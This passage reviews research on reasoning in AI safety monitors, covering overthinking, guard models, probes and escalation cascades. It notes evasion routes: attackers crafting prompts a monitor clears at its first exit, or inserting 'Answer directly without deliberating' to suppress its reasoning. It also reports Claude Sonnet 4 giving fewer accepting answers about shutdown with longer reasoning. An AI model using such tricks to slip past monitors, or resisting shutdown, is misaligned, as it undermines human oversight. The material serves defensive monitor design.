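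*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best strategy depends heavily on the model and the verifier as well as on difficulty. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared strategies on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no strategy was always best. But for a given type of model, the best achievable accuracy kept rising with the compute budget. An operator who replaces a monitor's model should therefore expect to retune the monitor's effort settings.

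Since 2025, researchers have also trained models to choose whether to reason. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) describes several such methods, including AdaptThink, which trains a model to choose between reasoning and answering directly, and ARM, which adds the options of a short chain of thought and computer code. These choices can follow difficulty fairly well. The model in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) skipped reasoning on up to 77.6% of questions in MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, and reasoned more often on the harder AIME competition.

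Training such a model can also fail completely. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) reports that a model trained with a standard reinforcement learning method soon stopped reasoning on all questions, even hard ones. The paper attributes this to how the method distributed reward among tokens, and its revised method treats the token that selects the mode separately from the rest of the response.

Commercial models now make this choice too. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides on each request whether to think and for how long, and developers set an effort level that makes it more or less likely to think. At the default level it almost always thinks, and at the lowest it skips thinking on simple tasks. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, August 2025) found that none of 33 models reasoned the right amount on both easy and hard questions. Reasoning models often wrote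 hundreds of tokens about the simplest questions without answering them any better.

Snell and colleagues expected extra computation to help most when a model already has the necessary knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested how much reasoning helps when the difficulty lies in knowing facts rather than working something out. It compared models with reasoning on and off (or at its minimum, for GPT-5) on two sets of factual questions. SimpleQA asks for single facts, and FRAMES asks questions that require combining several.

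| Model | Questions | Correct, off → on | Hallucinated, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 20% → 41% | 25% → 15% |
| GPT-5 | FRAMES | 15% → 65% | 10% → 15% |
| GPT-5-mini | SimpleQA | 15% → 22% | 82% → 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | FRAMES | 22% → 47% | 62% → 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA | 13% → 22% | 29% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | FRAMES | 17% → 33% | 25% → 26% |

Reasoning helped even with single facts, and it helped more when the model had to combine them. Making the reasoning longer helped much less than turning it on. On SimpleQA, reasoning gave Gemini 10 more correct answers per hundred questions but also 19 more hallucinated ones, so accuracy alone isn't enough to judge its effect. Similarly, a monitor could catch more harm after reasoning and still become less useful because its false alarms rose faster.

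### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models get worse as they reason for longer. They tested nine models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. Longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so the researchers wrote easy questions with distractions in them. In a typical prompt, the model reads about an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and has to give the number of fruits, which is always two.

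In the controlled experiments, the researchers told each model how much to think. In the natural ones, they sampled five answers to each question without setting a budget and compared shorter chains of thought with longer ones. With larger thinking budgets, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% when the distractions were probabilities, and to about 80% when they were computer code. It kept returning to the irrelevant details in its chains of thought. o3 stayed stable with the probabilities and improved with the code. DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop, from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only in the natural experiments. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning caused the drop, because a model may write more when it is already confused.

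Familiar wording also misled the models. When a trivial question resembled the birthday paradox, Opus 4 and R1 tried the paradox's complicated solution and became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. A monitor could make a similar mistake with a harmless request that resembles a famous jailbreak.

In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Including a few examples of real students and their grades largely solved this. Labelled examples might help a monitor in the same way, which would be easy to test.

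Other tasks gave mixed results. On logic puzzles, Opus 4 improved with a moderate reasoning budget, got worse with a larger one and then recovered. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave accepting answers 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with the most, whereas o3's rate rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

Pushing a model to keep reasoning can do more harm. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) prompted a model to wait and think more each time it was about to finish. Accuracy rose at first, then fell from 87.3% to 70.3% as the average chain of thought grew from 1,100 to 15,980 tokens. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in many experiments.

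However, some of these curves exaggerate the harm. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) points out that graphs of accuracy against length often count only the chains of thought still running at each length. Suppose four chains are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining chains falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

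Zhou and colleagues separated this effect from real changes in accuracy in six small open models. In one with 7 billion parameters, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept running improved by 20 points, but those that finished were mostly correct, and their removal lowered the average by 24.4 points. This effect doesn't account for the results of Gema and colleagues' controlled experiments, which compared budgets on the same full set of questions.

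To measure the harm directly, Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer, and had it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. The model kept the right answer in all four continuations from 348 of the points, and a few problems caused most of the losses. Stopping every chain at its best point, which requires knowing the correct answers, would have saved 39% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for this model and 2.5 for the larger one. None of the practical stopping rules they tried improved accuracy with less computation.

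Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, seem to find a much bigger problem. They tested six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters by cutting chains of thought short at many points. On average, final accuracy was 9.0 points below its peak, and 64% of the thinking came after the peak. The drop was only 1.8 points on MATH-500, which Zhou and colleagues also used, but it was 12.4 points on a programming benchmark and 17.0 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two papers' results are therefore consistent on MATH-500, and most of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of task.

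The 9-point average is probably too high as well. Guan and colleagues estimated accuracy at each cut from 16 sampled answers and took the highest estimate on each chain as its peak. An average chain has about 30 cuts, so the highest estimate is partly due to luck. If the model's true accuracy were 50% at every cut, the highest of 30 estimates would still be about 75% on average, and the chain would appear to lose 25 points. The effect is much smaller where the model almost always gives the same answer, as it often does on easy mathematics.

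Questions about images may be more vulnerable. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, called a reasoning chain harmful if the model would have answered correctly at some earlier point but ended up wrong. Harmful chains made up about 4% to more than 20% of the total, depending on the model and benchmark. This measure counts lucky early guesses as correct, but luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, and the rate was lower there (11%) than when the model had to write its own answer (24%). Stopping early cut redundant reasoning by up to half but didn't reduce harmful reasoning.

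Caldarella and colleagues also found that the length of a chain of thought is a poor guide to how much reasoning the question needs. Models often wrote long chains for questions they could have answered without reasoning. Length may be more useful as a sign of a wrong answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites an experiment in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones. If a monitor's chain of thought runs unusually long, passing the exchange to a different monitor or a person may work better than letting the first monitor continue.

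### What carries over to monitoring

The savings should carry over well to monitors. Early exits save the most computation when most inputs are easy, and nearly all the traffic a monitor reads is harmless, much of it plainly so. Reasoning only when it's likely to help also makes sense for a monitor, because its answer is often just "harmful" or "harmless" and may not need thousands of tokens of reasoning.

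The accuracy guarantees don't carry over to monitors, because they concern averages. Suppose a monitor flags 0.5% of exchanges, and a developer adds early exits with a tolerance of 2% disagreement with the full monitor. A version that exited immediately and cleared everything would disagree on only 0.5% of exchanges, so it would pass the test without catching any harmful ones.

The developer could instead test the early exits on harmful exchanges that the full monitor catches. About 150 of them in a row without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that early exits lose no more than 2% of such cases. But the guarantee of Schuster and colleagues also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Attackers can change their prompts after the developer sets the threshold, and they have good reason to look for ones that the monitor clears at its first exit. (They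 can also write inputs that keep an early-exit model running, to waste its compute.)

The rarity of harm could also make training harder. The *AdaThinking-E* model stopped reasoning even though it was trained on questions where reasoning helped. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never reasons and always answers "harmless" is right 99.99% of the time. To avoid this, a developer would need to train the monitor on a much higher share of harmful examples than real traffic contains, or penalize missed harm heavily in the reward, and then check that the monitor's scores are still calibrated on ordinary traffic.

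Text written by the people or models a monitor watches might also affect how long the monitor thinks. Anthropic advises developers that adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a user's message suppresses Claude's thinking on that turn. An attacker could put the same sentence in a harmful request. It is uncertain whether this would work on a monitor instructed to treat the request as evidence, but a fixed minimum of reasoning for escalated exchanges would make the trick less useful.

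The experiments on overthinking give reasons both to limit a monitor's reasoning and to avoid stopping it too soon. Long agent transcripts contain plenty of irrelevant detail, as did the fruit questions that Claude Opus 4 got wrong after more thought, and a classifier that reasons may also become overconfident. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues took 90 points in a model's reasoning where it had the right answer and inserted text that announced a mistake and gave a wrong answer. When they made the model answer immediately, as an early exit would, it was right only 32% of the time. When they let it continue, it was right 94% of the time, about as often as without the inserted text.

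## Experiments that switch a monitor's reasoning on and off

Most of the experiments on overthinking used mathematics problems and other questions with known answers. A more direct way to learn whether a monitor should reason is to run it on the same inputs with and without a chain of thought. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, did this for two tasks. In safety classification, a model decides whether a user's prompt or another model's response is unsafe. In hallucination detection, it reads a question, a source text and an answer, and decides whether the source supports the answer.

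The researchers tested ordinary language models (Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 1 to 32 billion parameters) with and without a request for reasoning in the prompt. They also tested models built to reason, such as QwQ-32B, and turned the reasoning off by inserting an empty thinking section at the start of the output. A third group consisted of models trained for these tasks, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that the researchers trained on safety examples.

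A written verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" gives an operator no threshold to adjust, so the researchers read a score from the model's probabilities. They wrote the beginning of the model's answer, up to where the next word had to be the verdict. If the model gave "Unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "Safe" 0.20, the score would be 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. With reasoning on, they let the model finish its chain of thought first, then read the score the same way.

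| Model | Task | Accuracy, direct → reasoning | Recall at a 1% false positive rate, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained on safety data | Safety | 76.9% → 80.6% | 40.0% → 13.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | Safety | 80.0% → 77.7% | 31.8% → 29.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Safety | 80.5% → 81.8% | 36.1% → 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | Safety | 80.4% → 80.6% | 31.7% → 8.1% |
| QwQ-32B | Hallucination | 81.4% → 85.8% | 51.8% → 39.2% |
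| Lynx-8B, trained to detect hallucinations | Hallucination | 71.9% → 83.0% | 46.5% → 35.4% |

Reasoning raised most models' accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5. At a 1% false positive rate, however, all nine models tested on safety and all ten tested on hallucinations caught less with reasoning, on average across the test sets.

A 1% false positive rate may be too strict a test for a reasoning monitor that runs second in a cascade. The second monitor in the earlier two-stage example had a 5% rate. At 5%, direct answers still caught more unsafe content than reasoning did in all nine safety comparisons (62.6% against 46.0% for the safety-trained Llama), but the ten hallucination comparisons were evenly split between the two methods. These results come from complete test sets, which may be easier than the inputs a first monitor would pass on.

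Reasoning helped most when the direct check was barely better than guessing. On FinanceBench, a set of finance questions, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 60% to 90%. At a 15% false positive rate, recall rose from 30% to 92%, but at 1% it rose only from 10% to 16%.

### Why confident errors reduce recall

Chegini and colleagues explain this result by saying that reasoning pushes scores to the extremes. With reasoning on, the safety-trained Llama mostly gave scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when it was wrong. With reasoning off, it gave more scores between 0.3 and 0.7.

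Recall at a given false positive rate depends only on how the monitor ranks inputs, so pushing every score towards 0 or 1 without changing the order would not change it. Recall falls when harmless inputs rise to the top of the ranking. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 harmless inputs and gives 150 of them scores above 0.99. A 1% limit allows only 10 false alarms, so the operator has to raise the threshold enough to exclude the other 140, which will also exclude many harmful inputs. The safety-trained Llama was in about this position, since it flagged 15.3% of harmless inputs at the default threshold after reasoning.

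In one example, the researchers measured the "unsafe" score after each token of Llama 3 8B's reasoning about a harmless prompt. It rose from 9% to 99%. The score also rose on average across all the inputs that models wrongly flagged after reasoning, but that average exaggerates the effect because inputs selected for their high final scores are likely to show a rise.

Reasoning also removes false alarms. Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe inputs when it answered directly. After reasoning it cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 others, which left 453. (Its overall accuracy on safety still fell, so it must also have cleared many unsafe inputs.)

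Recall depends on whether the remaining confident false alarms fit within the operator's limit. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of supported answers after reasoning. Its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. A stronger monitor whose reasoning rarely leads to a false alarm might therefore lose little from extreme scores.

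*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes a related effect in small models answering questions designed to mislead them. Larger reasoning budgets could raise the models' confidence more than their accuracy, though the evidence was stronger for some model sizes than for others.

### Stated confidence and combined scores

An operator who can't see a model's token probabilities could ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B on the safety task and compared these ratings with scores based on token probabilities from the same prompt. At a 1% false positive rate, the token scores caught 30.6% of unsafe content without reasoning and 16.8% with it. Stated confidence caught 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it.

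Reasoning improved detection based on stated confidence and worsened detection based on token scores, but the best result still came from token scores without reasoning. Stated confidence caught nothing on five of the nine test sets without reasoning and on four with it, probably because models choose from only a few numbers when they state their confidence. If more than 1% of harmless inputs receive the highest number, no threshold can catch anything without exceeding the 1% limit on false alarms.

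The wording of the prompt also affects recall. When QwQ-32B reasoned before answering, asking for a confidence number raised its token-score recall from 8.1% to 16.8%. On ToxicChat, a set of chatbot conversations, telling the model to answer "Unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%. Direct answers were still better overall.

The most promising remedy was to average the direct score and the reasoning score with equal weight. On CovidQA, this raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%, above either score alone, and it avoided most of the losses on the other hallucination test sets. On safety, the average beat the direct score for three of the five ordinary language models, but by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it was 3.1 points worse for Qwen 2.5 32B. A monitor that already reasons can add the direct score with little extra compute, because it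 doesn't need to generate more text. An operator who starts with the direct score would have to generate a full chain of thought for every input and would gain very little on safety.

### Guards trained to reason

Other researchers have reported large gains from reasoning. For *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o about 127,000 examples with their correct labels and had it write the reasoning that leads to each label. They trained Llama models to write similar reasoning before giving a verdict. They then found examples that the models judged correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, and trained the models to prefer the correct attempts.

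The team measured performance with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner averaged 84.1% across three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. GPT-4o with a chain of thought scored 78.6%, and Llama Guard 3, a guard of the same size that doesn't reason, scored 63.3%. GuardReasoner generated about 260 tokens per input, compared with 17 for a version trained without reasoning.

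That version without reasoning may have been a weak baseline. It was trained on all four source datasets and scored 67.5%, but another version, trained without reasoning on only one of them, scored 78.9%. The first stage of reasoning training raised the average to 83.3%, mostly by improving the detection of refusals and harmful prompts. It raised the score on harmful responses by only 0.3 points over the baseline.

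*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison on the same data. Na trained one version of a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model to give its verdict directly and another to reason first, keeping everything else the same. Over three training runs each, the average F1 was 81.42% for direct answers and 81.35% with reasoning. Na suggests that public test sets may be too easy for reasoning to help, and expects it to help more with policies that take several steps to apply.

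A monitor can also get a high F1 on these test sets even if its false positive rate would make it useless in practice. The safety-trained Llama in the Apple study had 76.9% recall and a 15.3% false positive rate when it reasoned. That gives an F1 of about 80% if half the inputs are harmful, but if only one in 10,000 is harmful, about 0.05% of its flags are correct.

GuardReasoner's results use F1 and, for one comparison, the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages over many thresholds. Neither metric shows recall at a strict false positive rate. Na measured this for the released 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which caught 10.1% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate. A direct classifier with 395 million parameters caught 44.8%. The two models have different architectures, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap, but the 10.1% is consistent with the Apple team's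 13.8% for a larger model trained on the same data.

Reasoning may help more when harmless parts are dangerous in combination. *ThinkingGuard* (2026) tested guards on images and text with such implicit hazards. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model found only 59% of the hazards, and the full system, which was trained to reason step by step, did much better. However, the full system also had better training, so the gain may not come from reasoning alone, and the comparison uses accuracy, recall and F1 at a single threshold.

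Another benefit is that people can check the reasoning. *OmniGuard* (2025), for example, gives a written critique with each verdict. Liu, Gao and colleagues had three annotators review GuardReasoner's apparent errors alongside its explanations. After they corrected the labels, its F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.1% to 89.9%. Part of that rise came from the method, because relabelling only a model's errors can't lower its score. The explanations may also have swayed the annotators.

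A developer might also get some of the benefit of reasoning without having the monitor reason about every input. *DT-Guard* (2026) uses written reasoning to train a 4-billion-parameter guard that outputs only labels, and this guard outperformed several others twice its size. Training with reasoning on every example made the guard worse once reasoning was switched off, whereas training with reasoning on selected examples improved it.

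### Tests on stronger models

The models in the Apple study had at most 70 billion parameters and are well behind today's best. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, as monitors. Their monitor protects chatbots run by Singapore's public service. On a test set of 770 harmless prompts and 159 attacks, they compared each model with thinking off and with a little thinking (up to 1,024 tokens, or low effort for the GPT models). Every model had a higher F1 score with thinking off.

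The models wrote some reasoning in both conditions, so this result is weaker evidence against reasoning than it sounds. The prompt made them draft a classification, criticise it and then decide. That prompt outperformed OpenAI's jailbreak-detection prompt, which asks for a direct verdict, on every model tested. The two prompts differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with a short, structured check helping and further free-form thinking adding nothing.

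The same test suggests that strong models make far fewer false alarms. With thinking off, GPT-5.1 caught 79% of the attacks, and its reported precision of 97.7% implies about 3 false alarms among the 770 harmless prompts, or 0.4%. With so few prompts, the true rate could be around 1%. These figures aren't comparable with the Apple results because the test sets differ. Still, a monitor this precise would make few confident errors, so a strict threshold would have few to exclude. Replicating the Apple study would require comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate with thinking on and off, which Le and colleagues did not report.

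*GMP* (2026) found a larger loss on a content moderation benchmark where posts can break several rules at once and the rules change. With thinking on, DeepSeek-V3.1's F1, averaged across categories, fell from 0.57 to 0.47, and GLM-4.5 also got worse. The paper suggests that long reasoning led the models away from the literal text of the rules, but it did not test this explanation.

Combining several models gave mixed results. In Le and colleagues' tests, adding GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.1 raised F1 from 0.880 to 0.896, but every four-model combination did worse than the best combination of three of its members. Weighting the models separately for each input may work better. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) did this with the full score distributions of several language-model judges. Its rankings were better than those from equal weighting, although the best method still depended on the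 task and the judges.

### Averaging several chains of thought

A single chain of thought commits the model to one line of argument, so the final score may not show how easily the model could have reached the opposite verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this in models that rated the quality of responses from 1 to 9. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities over the possible ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.103 when it rated responses directly and 0.039 when it reasoned first.

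The loss of spread sometimes reduced accuracy only slightly. When the researchers used the average rating to choose the better of two responses, reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0% to 87.4% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 79.3% to 72.7%. This again suggests that stronger models are less affected, although choosing the better response is a different task from finding rare harm.

Running the monitor several times and averaging the scores might restore the lost gradation, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Chegini and colleagues tested this. Averaging can help only with mistakes that vary between runs. The averaged monitor can meet a 1% false positive limit only if the share of harmless inputs that every run confidently flags is below 1%. The safety-trained Llama flagged 15.3% of harmless inputs in a single run, so nearly all of those errors would have to vary between runs.

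Na's results suggest that GuardReasoner's chain of thought might not determine its verdict. When Na generated new chains and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. Na also trained a probe on the model's internal state at the moment of the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the chain. The probe's average confidence in harm was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Na concludes from this that the model usually decides before it reasons.

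This seems to conflict with the Apple example, where the score rose from 9% to 99%. Both results can be true because a flat average can hide individual scores that rise or fall, and the Apple team averaged only over false alarms. The studies also used different models and different measures of confidence. A test of averaging on a strong monitor, with recall reported at a 1% false positive rate, would be more informative than either study. Averaging ten chains would require generating about ten times as much text as one, so it would suit escalated inputs best.

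### Probes on unfamiliar data

Probes can beat reasoning monitors, but they may fail on inputs unlike their training examples. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on several datasets from other sources. On average, the probes scored a high-stakes conversation above an ordinary one more than 91% of the time, about as often as medium-sized language models did. This measure, called AUROC, covers every threshold, so it can be high even when recall at strict thresholds is poor. In the Apple study, for instance, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's AUROC on hallucinations from 0.889 to 0.921 but lowered its recall at a 1% false positive rate.

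Oldfield and colleagues found that their probes also outperformed three language-model monitors, including the reasoning model o3-mini, at recognising harmful prompts in WildGuard, a standard dataset. They describe the comparison as preliminary, and o3-mini is an old model.

In an Alignment Forum post, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested a stronger monitor, GPT-5.2 reasoning at medium effort, on nine tasks that involve reading another model's chain of thought. They compared it with two methods that need less compute, probes and a simple classifier based only on which words appear and how often. On unfamiliar data, one of these methods beat the best GPT-5.2 monitor on six of the nine tasks.

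In one task, the monitor had to predict whether the model Qwen3-32B would stop thinking within the next 100 tokens. The researchers trained the probes on a mix of non-mathematical problems and tested them on mathematics puzzles. All the probes had an AUROC above 0.90, while GPT-5.2 did worse than chance. GPT-5.2 predicted that the model would stop within 100 tokens at least 93% of the time, but it did so in only half the cases.

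Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar bias towards flagging. They planted misleading hints in questions and had a language model monitor look for signs that the answering model had followed them. The monitor missed few cases in which the hint changed the answer, but it often flagged models that had kept their original answer. Training the monitor to cite evidence for its verdict gave a better balance between misses and false alarms on six of eight kinds of hint.

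Ivanova and colleagues wanted tasks that would help people develop better methods, so they looked for ones where a model reading the text falls short. The probes' six wins out of nine therefore don't show how often probes would beat reasoning monitors on safety problems in general. Predicting when a model will stop thinking is also very different from detecting harm, and a probe can use internal signals that never appear in the text. GPT-5.2 was competitive or better on several of the other tasks, and the researchers expect that a different prompt or model could do better.

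Model updates can cause problems for probes, as unfamiliar inputs can, because an update can change the activations that a probe reads even if the traffic stays the same. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that researchers usually test a probe on the same model version they trained it on. A reasoning monitor that reads only text doesn't depend on the model's activations, so an operator may want to keep one available to check the probe after each update.

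## Experiments on monitors that set their effort per input

The experiments in the last section kept reasoning either on or off for every input. Other researchers have built monitors that run a probe on every input and run a second check only when the probe's result is uncertain. In the best-documented ones, the second check is a larger probe or a language model that answers without a chain of thought. These monitors are therefore better tests of how to choose inputs for a second check than of whether long reasoning helps.

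### Adding terms to a probe

A linear probe gives each activation its own weight, so it can't represent a case where two activations matter only in combination. The truncated polynomial classifier of Oldfield and colleagues starts with a linear probe and adds terms that multiply activations together, first in pairs, then in threes, and so on up to fives. After n degrees, the score is:

score = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, with k running from 2 to n

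Here z is the list of activations at one layer, averaged over the prompt's tokens, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For each degree k, the classifier learns 64 lists of numbers uₖᵣ, called directions, and a weight λₖᵣ for each. It takes the dot product of z and each direction, raises it to the power k, multiplies it by the direction's weight and adds it to the score. The dot product is a sum, so raising it to the power k produces the combinations, which are products of k activations.

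The directions keep the classifier small. Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 activations per layer, so a separate weight for every pair would need 29 million weights, and one for every group of five would need more than four billion billion. With 64 directions per degree, the whole classifier has about 1.4 million weights.

The researchers trained the polynomial one degree at a time. They fitted and froze the linear probe, then fitted and froze a second-degree term to improve on it, and so on. This makes the score usable after any degree. When they trained the whole polynomial at once, the shortened versions were unreliable.

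At run time, the classifier converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), after each degree, and stops once the probability falls outside the band from τ to 1 − τ. Suppose τ is 0.1, z has only two entries, (1, 2), and each higher degree has one direction. With invented weights, the calculation could go like this:

1. The linear probe has w₀ = −0.4 and w = (0.5, 0.2). The score is −0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.5, which is a 62% chance of harm. That is between 10% and 90%, so the classifier continues.
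2. The second-degree direction is (1, 0.5), with weight 0.2. Multiplying it by z gives 2, and squaring gives 4, so the term adds 0.8. The score is now 1.3, or 79%, and the classifier continues.
3. The third-degree direction is (0, 1), with weight 0.15. Multiplying it by z gives 2, and cubing gives 8, so the term adds 1.2. The score is now 2.5, or 92%, and the classifier flags the prompt without computing the last two degrees.

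A pasta recipe with a linear score of −3 would have a 5% chance of harm and stop after the first step.

The main test used WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to trick safety systems. The table shows F1 on the test prompts when every prompt goes through the whole monitor. The neural-network probe has about as many parameters as the polynomial.

| Monitored model | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Fifth-degree polynomial |
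|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The extra terms added at most 1.4 points to the linear probe's F1 and almost nothing on Qwen3. Scores didn't always rise with each added degree. A modest change in the data had a much larger effect, with every probe scoring 9 to 13 points lower on the test prompts than on prompts held back from the training set.

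The extra terms helped more with some kinds of harm than others. On Gemma, they raised accuracy by almost 10 points both for prompts about private information and for prompts about social stereotypes. On ToxicChat, which the classifier had not been trained on, they cut the false positive rate at the default threshold from 12.5% to 8.0% and raised recall from 79% to 82%.

With the exit rule, the classifier often matched the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. The full polynomial has 1,381,889 parameters, 257 times the linear probe's 5,377. If 1% of prompts went through all five degrees and the rest stopped after the first, the average would be about 19,000 parameters per prompt, or 1.4% of the full polynomial's total.

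This saving is large relative to the classifier's own compute, but the classifier uses very little. It runs once per prompt, because it first averages the activations over all the tokens. The full polynomial takes about 3 million operations, whereas Gemma uses about 54 trillion to process a 1,000-token exchange. An operator could therefore run all five degrees on every prompt with no noticeable increase in compute. The exit rule would save much more if the final stage were a language model, an extension that Oldfield and colleagues suggest.

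### Counting hesitation in diffusion models

Most language models write one token after another. A diffusion language model instead starts with a response made up entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps, processing the whole text again at each step. A probe can therefore score the same exchange dozens of times. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, use these repeated scores to measure difficulty:

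1. A linear probe scores the exchange at every step.
2. The monitor counts the steps at which the score is within a set margin of the boundary between safe and unsafe. The researchers call these hesitation steps.
3. If the count is no higher than a set limit, the majority of the probe's verdicts decides. If it is higher, a larger probe reads the activations from the first hesitation step to the last and gives the final verdict.

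For example, suppose a response takes 32 steps and the limit is 10. An exchange with 3 hesitation steps gets the majority verdict. One with 14 hesitation steps, spread between steps 5 and 20, goes to the larger probe, which reads all 16 steps in that range. The researchers chose the margin so that about half of the training examples had at least one hesitation step, and trained the larger probe only on those examples.

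The number of hesitation steps predicted the linear probe's errors well. The probe's F1 was 10 to 14 points lower on exchanges with at least one hesitation step than on exchanges with none. With a narrower margin, under which 30% of exchanges had any hesitation steps, F1 was about 30 points lower on exchanges with the most steps than on those with none. A few hesitation steps made little difference.

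Some of this gap is unsurprising, since any reasonably calibrated probe is wrong more often near its decision boundary. The researchers also counted the steps at which the diffusion model was unsure which words to write. Those counts predicted the probe's errors less well, possibly because a model can be very unsure how to word something harmless, such as a poem. F1 levelled off at about 75 to 80% for the most uncertain exchanges, whereas it fell to between 55% and 77% for those with the most steps of this kind.

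Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on four diffusion models with 8 to 16 billion parameters. They used WildGuardMix, ToxicChat and OpenAI-Moderation, a set of 1,680 texts with labels for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. When the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, the monitor's F1 was 1.4 to 3.5 points above the best of eight other probe methods. (This F1 is the average of one score for the safe class and one for the unsafe class, so it isn't comparable with the polynomial classifier's.)

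Escalating only some exchanges improved accuracy and reduced computation. On ToxicChat, one version of the larger probe had an F1 of 87.7 when it judged every exchange and 90.3 when it judged only the escalated ones, while the average number of parameters in use fell from 1.05 million to 0.16 million. A probe trained only on hard cases may be worse at easy ones. On WildGuardMix, the same change raised F1 by only 0.3 points, so the benefit there was almost entirely reduced computation.

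On ToxicChat, F1 varied by less than 0.8 points as the limit on hesitation steps went from 4 to 27 out of 32. A linear probe alone scored about 77, so nearly all the improvement seems to come from the exchanges with the most hesitation. An operator could therefore escalate very few exchanges and keep most of the benefit.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

McKenzie and colleagues escalate to a language model instead of a larger probe. Their probe detects high-stakes conversations from a middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B. The cascade sends the conversations with probe scores nearest the median to a language model, then averages the two scores. They used the median rather than 0.5 because the probe's scores were not accurate probabilities.

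The language model doesn't reason in this design. In the prompted version, the researchers write two possible conclusions, one calling the conversation high-stakes and one calling it low-stakes, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. The fine-tuned version outputs a score directly.

When the language model was better than the probe, the cascade could typically match the model's AUROC with a third to a half of the compute. For example, running a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on only the 40% of conversations where the probe's scores were least certain, and using the probe's scores for the rest, worked as well as running it on all of them. Prompted Llama 3.3 70B was the best monitor in the study. No cascade beat its highest score, but one came close with much less compute. These savings are far smaller than the millionfold difference in compute between the probe and a language model,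 because the language model still processes a large share of the traffic.

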